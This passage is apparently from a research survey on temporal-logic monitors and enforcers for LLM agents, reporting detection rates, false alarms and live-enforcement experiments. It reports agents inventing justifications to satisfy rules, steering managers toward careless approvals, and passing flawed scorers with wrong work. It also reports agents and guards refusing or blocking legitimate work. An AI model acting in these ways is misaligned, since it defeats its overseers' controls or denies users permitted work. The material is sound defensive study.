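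On STAC, Kekatos and colleagues ran the same log through four monitors: their own, MonPoly, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and DejaVu. All four flagged the same 347 chains. This is good evidence that the software evaluates the formula correctly, but not that the formula or the labels are right, since all four monitors shared them. The researchers attribute the 136 misses to last steps outside the five types, such as edits to a calendar or a spam filter. At least one miss, the confirm_for_deletion chain, occurred instead because the agent's own call counted as an approval.

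### A rule about the payee

The banking traces do contain some usable history. The agent can look up past transactions, and the results name the people and companies that the account has dealt with. Kekatos and colleagues used this for a narrower rule:

□∀p (transfer(p) → ◆known_payee(p)).

A payee is known if it appeared earlier in the trace as a sender or recipient in the account data. A mention in the body of an email doesn't count. The verdict now depends on history, so the same transfer can pass in one run and fail in another.

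| Rule, banking tasks only | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment without an approval | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Any transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |

The 44.0% is lower than the 79.2% for banking above because it counts only the payment rule, not all five. The narrower rule removes five false alarms but misses 53 more of the 576 attacks. With only 25 harmless runs, the confidence intervals for 44.0% and 24.0% overlap widely, so Kekatos and colleagues pooled the 700 harmless banking runs from all the models in AgentDojo. On these runs, the narrower rule removed 75 alarms and added none, with a reported p-value of about 10⁻²³.

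That p-value overstates the evidence. The narrower rule can fire only where the general one does, so it could not have added an alarm. The 700 runs are also far from independent, because they are 28 sets of recordings of the same 25 tasks. The results by model are more useful. The benign firing rate fell for 20 of 22 models and rose for none, with a median drop of 8 percentage points. The direction seems reliable across models, but the size of the gain on other banking tasks is unknown.

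A similar rule for office tasks flags emails to addresses outside the user's contacts. It lowered the rate of firing on benign runs from 15.2% to 10.9%, but also lowered detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. When both narrower rules replaced their general versions in the full set of five, the overall rate of firing on benign runs fell only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because the other rules still fired on the same runs.

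"Known payee" is also only a rough proxy for "a payee the firm owes". The monitor flags the first invoice from a new supplier but not a tenfold overpayment to an existing one. Any verdict of this kind is also only as reliable as the history the monitor reads.

### Mistakes in the labels

The labelling function in this study classifies a tool's action by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tool's name. Kekatos and colleagues chose the words before they measured any results, then found two mistakes during validation. The approval word "ack" also matched the names of Slack tools, so the function labelled 595 ordinary calls as approvals, and each one stopped the rules from flagging anything for the rest of its run. The word "transaction" matched tools that only list past transactions, so reading an account statement counted as making a payment.

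Correcting the two mistakes raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered benign firing from 31.7% to 29.3%. For Slack tasks alone, detection rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. The corrections are clearly right, and the paper gives the figures from before and after. Still, a few wrong matches in a word list had lowered the overall detection rate by more than eight points, and an operator who never checked the list against real tool names would have had no sign of the problem.

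Kekatos and colleagues then labelled 54 tools by hand, without looking at the detection results. The word list agreed with the hand labels on 47 of them, or 87%. With the hand labels in the replay, detection rose to 79.9%, but benign firing rose to 43.9%. The word list had missed some risky tools, and once the labels included them, the rules flagged every use, benign or not. Better labelling can't fix this because the rules had lost their exceptions.

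### What the recordings leave out

The missing approvals are part of a wider gap. These benchmarks exist to measure whether attacks succeed, and they record little else that a temporal rule could use:

| Field | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Payee or recipient | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | none | none | none |
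| State before and after the action | none | none | none |

These traces have no timestamps, so they can't be used to test rules with time windows. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs for this. In one, an agent exports data 12 hours after a person's consent and again 48 hours after it, and a rule with a 24-hour window flags only the second export. They also generated 1,400 labelled traces for seven such policies, and MonPoly classified every one correctly. As they point out, they created both the traces and the policies, so the perfect score shows that the operators work as defined, but not how often an agent in use would act on expired consent.

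A better log format would only partly solve the approval problem. Every AgentDojo run has one user message, which sets the task. The agent then works alone, so nobody can approve a proposal. STAC's users send an average of 2.6 messages per chain, and a text search of those messages finds language that might grant permission in 70 of the 483 chains. That language comes before the harmful step in only three of them.

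For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues counted approvals in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose written policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing any data. Its 1,980 recorded conversations average seven user messages each. In 1,039 of them (52.5%), the customer gives permission before the change, always in reply to an agent message with no tool call. Approvals are therefore easy to find when a benchmark includes someone who can give them.

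About 1,756 of the conversations include a change to the data, and in roughly 700 of those the search found no permission beforehand. Either the agent didn't ask for permission or the customer agreed in words that the search missed, and the paper doesn't separate the two. τ-bench has no labels for attacks, so it can't be used to measure a detection rate. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining its style of conversation with AgentDojo's labels. They also propose a twelve-field record for each event, including the time, the recipient, an approval number and the state before and after.

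In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote formal policies for the shop, airline and telecom tasks in τ²-bench, a later version in which a simulated customer can confirm or refuse. The policies use operators for the past, such as "once" and "since". When the researchers replayed runs from agents without a guard, they found that at least 33 forbidden calls across 28 runs had gone through and changed data. Among the calls that their guard stopped in other runs, 338 were changes that the customer hadn't confirmed, so the history condition matters in this setting.

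In LeanGuard, the host system records each confirmation as a separate event instead of searching the conversation for phrases like "go ahead". It ties the confirmation to the exact proposal and the current state of the data, and accepts it only once. This would settle the ambiguous "yes" that could refer to either of two payments. The guarantee Sankar and colleagues prove still depends on the guard's observations matching the real database.

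### One real alarm in 420

Detection and benign firing rates don't tell an operator how many alarms will be real, because that also depends on how common harmful runs are. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is harmful, and apply the AgentDojo rates to 100,000 runs:

| | Runs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 29,271 | 70,629 |

The monitor flags 29,341 runs, of which 70 are harmful, so about one alarm in 420 is correct. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need more than 2,400 hours to check them all, and would still not see the 30 harmful runs that the monitor missed.

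The benchmark has 1,931 successful attacks and 123 harmless runs, so 97% of the alarms on it are real. That share falls quickly as attacks become rarer. If one run in ten is harmful, about one alarm in five is real, and if one run in 100 is harmful, about one in 42 is. These base rates are assumptions. An agent that reads mail from strangers all day will presumably face more attacks than one that works on internal files.

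Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules with this benign firing rate could pick out runs for human review but shouldn't block actions. They help reviewers only modestly when harm is rare. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who opened only flagged runs would find one harmful run in every 420. With the known-payee rule, at its rates on banking tasks, that improves to about one in 340.

For half of the alarms to be real at this base rate and the same detection rate, a monitor could fire on only about 0.07% of harmless runs. A sample of 123 harmless runs is too small to show that a monitor meets this limit. As a rule of thumb, a test with no false alarms in *n* independent runs supports a rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so showing a rate below 0.07% would take about 4,300 harmless runs without an alarm. Anyone who wants to recommend a monitor as a gate probably needs large samples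 of ordinary work more than further attacks.

### Language models as labellers and as judges

A list of words is the crudest kind of labelling function. Alamdari and colleagues tested language models as labelling functions and compared two ways to check a log with them. In one, the model only labels the events, and LTL progression computes the verdicts. In the other, the model reads the log and the rules in English and judges compliance itself. The logs came from language-model agents in three simulated environments. The agents were given the rules but sometimes broke them.

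| Environment | Task | One of the rules | Labelling accuracy, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | Deliver 20 packages by truck | Deliver package 2 before package 1 | 77–79% |
| TextWorld | Cook a given meal | After taking an item, examine it at the next step | 87–99% |
| ScienceWorld | Measure a temperature | After opening a door, go through it at the next step | 98–99% |

One group of judges received only the log and the rules. A second group also received examples of compliance and violation for each rule, and a third received those examples plus a correct list of the propositions that held at each step. Alamdari and colleagues scored every method on 40 runs with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported violations that are real with the share of real violations that the method reports.

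The combination of a labelling model and progression scored highest in all three environments. Even small models that only had to label matched or beat the largest models that judged whole logs. The third group of judges was given the correct labels and didn't have to recognise any events, but this didn't reliably improve their results. Their difficulty therefore seems to be tracking order and timing over many steps, which a monitor does mechanically.

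The scoring favours the monitor, though. Alamdari and colleagues produced the reference answers by running the same monitor, with the same formulas, on perfect labels. Their method could lose points only through labelling errors, while a judge could also lose them by interpreting the English rules differently. One TextWorld rule allows taking the knife only if a cut follows within four steps, and requires the auditor to report a violation at the fourth step and no earlier. A judge that noticed the unused knife but reported it at another step would probably lose points. If a formula misstated its rule, the reference answers would contain the same mistake.

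The strongest judges were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, so newer models may do better. The judges also had no tools. A model that could run code might write a small monitor and run it on the log, but it would then in effect be using the method the judges were compared with.

In a second set of experiments, Alamdari and colleagues isolated the problem of timing. They generated traces of random events, such as a red oval next to a deer, and asked models whether a trace satisfied a constraint. The simple constraint was ◇(A ∧ ○◇B), meaning that A happens and B happens at some later step. They varied the gap between A and B from 1 to 1,000 steps. Half of the traces satisfied the constraint, so guessing would score 50%.

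Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about ten steps and then dropped to near chance. Frontier models handled the simple constraint at every gap, but they declined similarly on a branching constraint with 16 possible paths. Accuracy also fell when models had to judge up to 20 constraints at once, or when each step described more objects. Across seven types of constraint, each tested in three wordings, no wording reliably helped.

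Because the traces get longer as the gap grows, the experiment can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of trace length. It also doesn't compare the models with a monitor. Alamdari and colleagues left theirs out on the grounds that it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct. Labels are trivial to assign in these traces, but not in an email conversation.

### How labelling errors add up

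The soundness theorem of Alamdari and colleagues holds only for perfect labels, and none of the six models produced those in any of the three environments. Even a small error rate matters over a long run. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a labelling error, the chance of at least one error in 200 steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

So 87% of such runs violate the theorem's assumption. For a 95% chance of completing 200 steps without an error, the labelling function could make only about one error in 3,900 steps.

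Many errors don't affect the verdict. If a monitor for the payee rule misses an approval for Acme, the verdict is still correct unless the agent later pays Acme. Lazy evaluation, which checks for approval only at each transfer, also needs fewer correct answers. With 12 transfers and a 1% error rate per answer, the chance of at least one error is 11%. This may also be why labels that were only 77% to 79% accurate in IPC-Trucks still produced better audits than the judges. But the theorem doesn't bound how wrong the verdicts can be when the labels are imperfect, so users of the method have to measure that for each rule.

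The IPC-Trucks results cast doubt on the assumption that errors are independent. A small Qwen model and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same, despite differing greatly in ability. This is probably because some propositions, such as whether an area of the truck is free, depend on earlier steps that the text of a single action doesn't mention. If so, the models make the same mistakes in the same places. Such errors affect fewer runs than independent errors would, but they recur whenever the situation does, and a second model used as a cross-check would repeat them.

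### What the agent would have done next

Replaying a recorded run can show whether and where a monitor would have stopped it. Xiao and colleagues prove this for safety properties. If the environment behaves as the rule assumes, a finished trace violates such a rule if and only if a live monitor would have reported a permanent violation at some point in the trace. Checking a recorded run against the payee rule therefore finds the same transfer to Birch that a gate would have refused. The result doesn't extend to the invoice rule, because a finished session can violate that rule even if a live monitor raised no alarm before the end.

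The proof applies to one fixed trace, but a gate changes the trace. If the gate blocks the transfer to Birch, the agent might ask the manager for approval, drop the task, repeat the call or look for another way to pay. The recording doesn't show which of these the agent would do, because nothing blocked it in the recorded run.

For this reason, the 70.1% is not the share of attacks that a gate would prevent, since a blocked agent might cause the same harm through an action that the five rules don't cover. The 29.3% is also not the share of tasks that would fail. Some would only wait a minute for a manager's approval, although in AgentDojo, where nobody is there to give it, they might fail outright. Kekatos and colleagues therefore don't compare their figures with those for AgentDojo's own defences, which come from live agents. Alamdari and colleagues also needed live agents to test their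 interventions.

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) used one set of rules both to score finished traces and to check calls before they ran, so their results show how much checking calls can change a run. When the system blocked a call with a warning but let the agent insist, agents continued past points where they would otherwise have stopped, and the traces grew longer. When the system ended the run after three violations of the same rule, the traces became shorter, and four of the seven models had their worst results of the three settings compared.

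## Experiments with agents under live enforcement

Unlike replay, a live test shows what the agent does after the enforcer refuses an action. Several groups ran such tests in 2025 and 2026, mostly in simulated shops, banks and offices. Their results depend on how the enforcer responds to a violation and on whose rules define one.

### Responses to a predicted violation

Suppose an agent is about to propose a transfer to Birch, whom no manager has approved. The enforcer has at least five options:

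| Response | At this step | In the rest of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The transfer does not run, and the agent gets an error message | The agent has to choose another action, with the refusal in its context |
| Resample | The model generates several alternatives, and the enforcer picks the least risky | The agent continues without learning that it nearly broke a rule |
| Remind | The enforcer adds the rule to the prompt, and the model chooses again | The reminder may also influence later steps |
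| Substitute | Another model chooses the action | The agent continues from an action it did not choose |
| Ask a person | The run pauses until someone decides | The agent has a decision to act on, but the situation may have changed while it waited |

Blocking is the only response in the table that guarantees on its own that this transfer won't happen. A person can approve the transfer by mistake, and a model can make it despite a reminder. Resampling fails if every alternative also pays Birch. If each sample independently has a 60% chance of paying Birch, all five samples in a set will do so 8% of the time. At 95% per sample, that rises to 77%, so resampling helps least when the model is very likely to choose the forbidden action. Designers can combine the methods, for example by giving one reminder and then blocking.

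Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, lets each rule specify whether to block a tool call, redirect it to a safe alternative or pass it to a person. It can also withhold a tool's result from the agent if the result breaks one of the rule's assumptions. This protects the agent from a bad input but doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

### Three interventions based on prediction

Alamdari and colleagues tested resampling, reminders and substitution with their monitor, TRAC. At each step, TRAC estimated the probability of a violation of each rule within the next three steps. If the estimate was above a threshold, it intervened in one of three ways:

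- In the resampling condition, the model produced five outputs, and TRAC chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- In the reminder condition, TRAC put the remainder of the formula into the prompt in English and told the model to double-check.
- In the substitution condition, a second copy of the same model chose the action. Its prompt contained the rules but not the task.

The agents delivered packages, cooked meals or mixed paints in the three simulated environments from the auditing experiments, with 40 runs per method. Every agent, including those without any intervention, received the rules in its prompt at every step, so the comparison measures what TRAC adds beyond those instructions.

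Violation rates fell in all three environments, and every combination of model and environment improved with at least one method. The second finding is weakened by the fact that, even if none of the three methods had any effect, at least one would appear to reduce violations in about three combinations out of four by chance. The size of the improvement also varied by model and environment, so an operator who has to choose one method in advance can't count on the gain from the best of the three.

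Alamdari and colleagues deliberately chose models that could follow the task instructions but were not so capable that violations were rare. This makes sense for an experiment of this size, because a model that broke a rule in one run out of 50 would probably do so at most once in 40 runs, too rarely to show whether an intervention helped. But the reductions are weak evidence of how much a stronger agent would benefit, since it would commit fewer violations in the first place.

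The interventions did not significantly reduce the environments' reward for task progress, which is some evidence that the agents didn't comply merely by doing less. But with 40 runs per method, the experiments could easily have missed a modest reduction.

### Enforcement on customer-service tasks

The other systems check proposed tool calls before they run. They differ in how they express the rules:

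| System | Form of the rules | Live tests | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAC | LTL | Delivery, cooking and science simulations | Mid- to high-capacity models |
| Agent-C | Its own language, translated into first-order logic | τ-bench shop and airline | Three sizes of Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 |
| ContrAgent | Assumptions and guarantees in LTLf | SOPBench, seven service domains | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite |
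| MENTOR | LTL for order, with separate constraints on arguments | MANTRA, SOPBench and SOP-Bench | Four open-weight models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| AgentSpec | Triggers, conditions and responses | A baseline in the Agent-C and MENTOR studies | Open-weight models |
| Progent | Checks on arguments, which a language model may revise during the run | A baseline in the MENTOR study | Open-weight models |
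| DynaGuard | A policy in English, judged by a second model | A baseline in the Agent-C and MENTOR studies | Open-weight models |

Kamath and colleagues ran Agent-C on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. One of their rules lets the agent open an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer by email and that customer owns the order. Like the payee rule, this rule connects two calls through their data.

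They report *conformance*, the share of runs that followed the policy, and *utility*, the share that followed the policy and also completed the task:

| Agent and guard | Shop: conformance | Shop: utility | Airline: conformance | Airline: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
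| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

Stronger models broke fewer rules but still broke some, especially when the customer wanted something forbidden. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in four of 17 adversarial shop scenarios and completed the harmful goal in five. In one scenario, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, and the model tried to issue it even though its prompt contained the rule against this. With Agent-C, the model refused and passed the customer to a human. Kamath and colleagues report 100% conformance and no harm for every model with Agent-C across all the adversarial scenarios.

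### Scoring with the enforced rules

Agent-C releases a call only if the resulting trace complies with its specification, and Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally complies. The 100% conformance scores therefore confirm that the software behaves as proved, but they don't measure the quality of the specification, because any specification would have produced the same score, even one that forbids nothing.

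The same problem arises for any enforcer. A perfect enforcer of a formula φ lets through only traces that satisfy φ, so the rate of φ-violations is zero whatever φ is. Suppose a firm enforces formula C, under which an approval for any payee clears every transfer. In 90 of 100 runs the agent pays the approved company, and in the other 10 it pays Birch after the manager has approved only Acme. The violation rate is zero under formula C but at least 10% under formula D, which ties the approval to the payee and amount. The firm needs to know how many of the traces defeat the goal behind the rule, and the violation rate under C doesn't measure that.

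Measuring the violation rate under enforcement is useful when the enforcer can fail. TRAC's predictions are estimates, and a model can ignore TRAC's reminders, so the fall in violations shows that the interventions work. Alamdari and colleagues also scored the runs with perfect labels, which can reveal violations that an enforcer missed because of wrong labels. But they scored with the same formulas that the enforcer used, so a misstated rule would go undetected, as in their auditing experiments.

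In the Agent-C study, the circularity extends to harm and utility. Under the paper's definition, a run is harmful only if it violates the policy *and* completes the harmful task. Harm must therefore be 0% when conformance is 100%, even if the agent found a compliant way to give the customer everything the attack was after. Kamath and colleagues wrote a list of malicious actions for each scenario by hand, and they could have provided an independent measure by reporting how often those actions occurred, regardless of conformance.

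Utility has the opposite problem, because it gives the unguarded agent no credit for a task it completed while breaking a rule. On the airline tasks, unguarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied and succeeded in 42% of runs and broke a rule in another 30%, so its total completion rate could be anywhere from 42% to 72%, depending on how many of the non-compliant runs also finished the task. Agent-C's 43.5% is near the bottom of that range. The shop results are ambiguous in the same way, with a range of 76.5% to 83.5% for the unguarded agent and 80.5% with Agent-C. The results show that Agent-C increases the number of tasks completed within the rules, which is what a firm should want, but not that the agent can still complete as many tasks overall.

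To compare Agent-C with AgentSpec, Kamath and colleagues wrote the same policies in AgentSpec's rule language and had it reject calls that broke them, but 16% of the Qwen3-32B shop runs still failed their conformance test. Either AgentSpec's language couldn't express some of the conditions or the translation left something out. The gap between AgentSpec's 84% and Agent-C's 100% is therefore at least partly a difference between two encodings of a policy, and the test scored runs against Agent-C's encoding.

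In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Agent-C's shop specification from the policy text. An agent based on Qwen3-8B then reached 100% conformance and 42.1% utility, the same as with the handwritten rules. The matching utility is better evidence than the matching conformance that the translation was sound, because utility depends partly on τ-bench's own check of the finished task.

### Scores that do not come from the enforcer

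The live test of ContrAgent used the labels in SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in which each task is marked as permitted or forbidden. The agent should complete the permitted tasks and refuse the forbidden ones. In a live run, wrongly blocked actions appear as permitted tasks that the agent fails to finish. Xiao and colleagues compared four conditions with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | The same, with 10 or more constraints | Forbidden tasks refused |
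|---|---|---|---|
| No procedures in the prompt, no guard | 91% | 100% | 32% |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 18% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 6% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 100% | 98% |

Telling the model about the procedures made it much safer, but it also refused a lot of legitimate work, especially when there were many constraints. The judging model blocked even more. ContrAgent avoided most of this loss, although on tasks with only one or two constraints the agent completed 78% of the permitted ones, compared with 93% without a guard. On the weaker Flash-Lite model, the agent refused only 45% of forbidden tasks with prompting alone and 98% with ContrAgent. Its completion rate on permitted tasks fell to 68% with ContrAgent, so enforcing the rules didn't make up for the model's weakness at the tasks themselves.

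However, the labels are not completely independent of the rules, because Xiao and colleagues compiled their contracts from the structured procedures that the benchmark publishes for each domain. The 98% shows that this compilation worked and that enforcing the contracts stops forbidden tasks. A company with only a vague manual would have to write the rules first, and this test did not measure how well that would go.

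Even with the structured procedures, the contracts caught only 75.1% of the 5,435 recorded unsafe runs that Xiao and colleagues replayed from 23 models, missing about 1,350. Giving the checker perfect information about whether the main action had succeeded raised the rate only to 75.4%, and the researchers attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the contracts. The replay rate isn't directly comparable with the live figure, which comes from one model and a smaller set of tasks.

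Anand and colleagues come closer to an independent test. A language model writes MENTOR's formulas from each manual's English text, and the benchmarks score the runs with their own compliance evaluators. The same researchers built MANTRA, the benchmark with most of the tests, so their reading of a manual could influence both the formulas and the scoring. They also used two domains of SOPBench (which they call AgentOrca), a benchmark from another group. Qwen3-8B completed 23% of SOPBench's healthcare tasks correctly in all five attempts without a guard, and 92% with MENTOR.

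Such scores can reveal bad formulas. On MANTRA's operations tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded in all three attempts on 64% of tasks when Claude Opus 5 had written the formulas, but on 34% when a Claude Sonnet model had. Qwen3-8B did slightly better on the shop tasks with the weaker Sonnet model's formulas, so using a stronger model does not guarantee better ones. If Anand and colleagues had scored the runs only with the enforced formulas, the drop on the operations tasks could have gone unnoticed.

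In one domain of their test of labelling models, the agent did much worse with an enforcer that relied on a poor labelling function than with no enforcer. Qwen3-8B succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 did the labelling, but on 5% when Qwen3 did it itself. Without an enforcer, it had succeeded on at least 33% of tasks by a stricter measure, which required success in all five attempts. On the shop tasks, the choice of labelling model made little difference.

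An outside score can also be wrong. SOP-Bench, a different benchmark despite its name, has a patient-registration tool that ignores its inputs and always returns the correct stored answer. Its scorer checks the outputs but not the inputs. Anand and colleagues found that in 68% of the runs scored as successful for unguarded Qwen3-8B, and 48% for Llama 3.1, the agent had registered a patient with details that didn't match its own earlier lookups. An experimenter who trusted this scorer would underestimate the benefit of enforcement, because unguarded agents got credit for incorrect work.

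An agent can also violate a policy without causing harm. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded τ²-bench runs in which Claude 3.7 had reached the right final state, and found that 97% to 99% of them broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. The share of tasks the model completed within the policy on all four attempts was zero with that rule included and between 19% and 59%, depending on the domain, without it. An enforcer could greatly reduce the violation rate by fixing only the format of the agent's messages, which would make little noticeable difference to customers.

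### Agents that stall or take another route

An agent blocked from one action may not find another way to complete its task. In a MANTRA task, a user asks for a business-class seat on a short flight, which the travel manual forbids without an urgent reason. The correct response is to book economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest an alternative. In five runs the agent never booked any flight, so it followed the manual but failed the task.

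Blocked agents can get stuck in loops. In one airline run, DynaGuard blocked 50 consecutive calls by a small Gemma 4 model, including simple lookups, because it wrongly treated user confirmation as necessary before any action. The agent cycled through the same three calls until the run reached its limit. DynaGuard's judge receives the calls that ran but not the ones it has already blocked, so it had no record that its advice wasn't working. Other agents stop too early. In ContrAgent's healthcare test, the completion rate fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after a refusal, although it was free to.

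An agent may also find an action that the rule allows but its author didn't foresee, and an error message can suggest one. When the travel tool rejected a business-class booking, its error message listed an urgent business need as a requirement, and unguarded agents often responded by inventing one. An invented need would satisfy a rule that merely requires a stated reason, and the firm would pay for a seat it never meant to allow. With DynaGuard in place, the judge rejected the invented reason in 10 runs and accepted it in two. MENTOR blocked it in the one run where it came up, because its rule requires the reason to be in the user's original request.

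The payee rule has a similar gap, because an agent that is refused can talk the manager into a careless approval. An experiment that counts unapproved transfers would record that run as a success.

It can be hard to tell a workaround from a scoring mistake. In ContrAgent's university domain, the benchmark scored the agent as correctly refusing only 83% of forbidden tasks. Xiao and colleagues explain that the agent had made a permitted change to a target that the scorer couldn't distinguish from the forbidden one. If so, the enforcer was right to allow the change and the benchmark shouldn't have counted it as a failure. But a real workaround would look much the same in the final data, so someone would have to read the runs to tell which had happened.

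Physical agents add another complication, because an action can become unsafe after it has started. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated robot agents with a supervisor that keeps checking during execution and can interrupt, roll back or hand control to a person. Across 1,000 trials, the supervisor intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action, unsafe continuation fell from 100% to 22.2%. Filters that only checked actions beforehand stopped unauthorised ones equally well but detected none of the later problems. The supervisor did not use temporal-logic rules, so the result supports continued monitoring in general more than any particular formalism.

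### Guidance after a refusal

Defenders of enforcement can reply that agents stall because of bad feedback, and that an agent will usually recover if the enforcer tells it what to do next. When MENTOR blocks a call, it quotes the relevant part of the manual and suggests a specific call that would comply, either a missing earlier step or the same call with corrected arguments. It also reminds the agent of unfinished duties and prevents it from ending the task while any remain, up to a limit on the number of calls.

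Anand and colleagues delivered this guidance in two ways. The *prompt shield* adds text to the tool's reply. The *token shield* also changes the model's word choices while it writes a call, ruling out forbidden options and making useful ones more likely. Averaged over the four open-weight agents, the share of single runs that succeeded on MANTRA was as follows:

| Guard | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch (a synthetic domain) | Shop | Airline |
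|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 51% | 31% | 45% |
| DynaGuard | 36% | 48% | 26% | 36% |
| Progent | 58% | 48% | 34% | 46% |
| AgentSpec | 65% | 48% | 39% | 51% |
| MENTOR, prompt shield | 76% | 72% | 48% | 65% |
| MENTOR, token shield | 69% | 70% | 49% | 63% |

Blocking without much guidance sometimes helped. AgentSpec raised success in three of the four domains, presumably because it stopped some errors that would have made a run fail. DynaGuard, whose judge often misread the manual, lowered success in all four. MENTOR did best on average, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its guidance. MENTOR also uses a language model to label events, checks arguments more precisely than Progent, and keeps the agent from finishing early, any of which could explain part of the gap.

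The benefit was smaller for some stronger agents. With the prompt shield, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 78% on the operations tasks and stayed at 67% on the airline tasks, where GPT-5.4 mini rose from 47% to 65%. The small Llama 3.1 model often ignored written advice and repeated blocked calls, and it did well consistently only with the token shield. Agent-C's results suggest that the method of refusal also matters. With Qwen3-8B on the shop tasks, backing up within a call gave 42.1% utility, while rejecting the whole call and prompting again gave 36.5%. Both methods had 100% conformance.

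A shield that specifies an agent's next call does part of the agent's job. That is fine for a company that wants its travel booked correctly, but a mistake in the formula can then steer the agent toward a bad action as well as let one through. Under formula C, the shield would advise a blocked agent to obtain an approval, and an approval for any payee would unblock the payment to Birch, so the agent could get around the policy by following the shield's advice.

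Guidance also helps less when someone else must take the next step. MENTOR acts only on tool calls, and Anand and colleagues say it doesn't apply to settings that require interaction with people, so they adapted τ²-bench for their shop and airline tasks. An enforcer can tell an agent to check the distance before booking a flight, and the agent can do that at once, but neither can supply a manager's approval.

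## What monitors have found in deployed software and systems

In the experiments with live agents, the researchers chose the tasks and usually knew which outcomes were harmful. When a monitor runs on software already in use, nobody has labeled the outcomes in advance, so someone has to investigate each alarm to find out whether anything was wrong. The most thorough study of such monitoring used ordinary Java programs.

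### Two hundred Java projects

In *How Good are the Specs*, Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues (2016) monitored the tests of 200 open-source Java projects against 199 formal rules about Java's standard library. People had written 182 of the rules from the library's documentation. A program had *mined* the other 17, or inferred them from recorded runs of software that used the library. Every project already passed its own tests, so any bug the monitor found was one the tests had missed.

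The hand-written rules produced about two million reports, most of them repeats from the same lines of code. Counting each combination of rule and line once left 5,263 violations. The researchers set aside 21 rules that were broken or unlikely to reveal bugs, which accounted for about 4,700 of these. They inspected the remaining 533, plus 119 from automatically generated tests, and a random sample of 200 violations of mined rules. An extended version of the study, by Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, in *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, gives the full breakdown:

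| | Hand-written rules | Mined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules monitored | 182 | 17 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| Judged to be real bugs | 110 | 4 |
| Judged to be false alarms | 530 | 186 |
| Too hard to classify | 12 | 10 |
| False alarms as a share of those classified | 82.81% | 97.89% |
| Rules that found at least one bug | 11 | 3 |

The 82.81% false-alarm rate makes the hand-written rules look better than they are, because it leaves out the noisiest ones. Four of the discarded rules fired every time a program called certain methods. If none of the 4,700 discarded violations was a real bug, the rate for the full set would be about 98%.

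These percentages are shares of *alarms*, so the comparable figure for the AgentDojo rules is the estimate that one alarm in 420 is real when harm is rare, not their benign firing rate of 29.3%.

Sorting real alarms from false ones was slow. When the projects' own tests violated hand-written rules, two reviewers independently classified each violation, which took each of them 4 to 54 minutes, and a third checked the ones they thought were bugs. A single reviewer inspected each violation from the automatically generated tests. Legunsen and colleagues estimate that the work took more than 1,200 hours, including preparing fixes and corresponding with developers, or about 1.4 hours per violation inspected. The reviewers did not know the code, and a company's own staff might work faster on its own agents, but the five minutes per alarm assumed earlier for AgentDojo still looks optimistic.

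### Why correct code broke the rules

One of the least reliable rules is a standard teaching example in runtime verification. It requires a program to check that an iterator, an object that steps through a collection one item at a time, has another item before requesting it. Of the 154 violations that the reviewers could classify, 150 were false alarms. The rule accepts only the iterator's own check, but a program that has just checked the size of a list, or just added something to it, can safely take the first item without that check. A payee rule would have the same fault if it accepted only approvals from the firm's approval tool and the manager approved some payments by phone.

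The map rule from the overhead tests, which forbids changing a map while the program steps through it, raised false alarms in all nine cases that the reviewers inspected. Adding a new key during the loop makes Java throw an error, but replacing the value of an existing key is harmless. Both operations use the `put` method, and the rule treated every call to it as a forbidden change. When Legunsen and colleagues asked other developers of the monitoring tool why anyone would use this rule, one replied that rule writers have to trade accuracy against simplicity. They can write a more precise rule, or write a crude one quickly and sort through the false alarms by hand.

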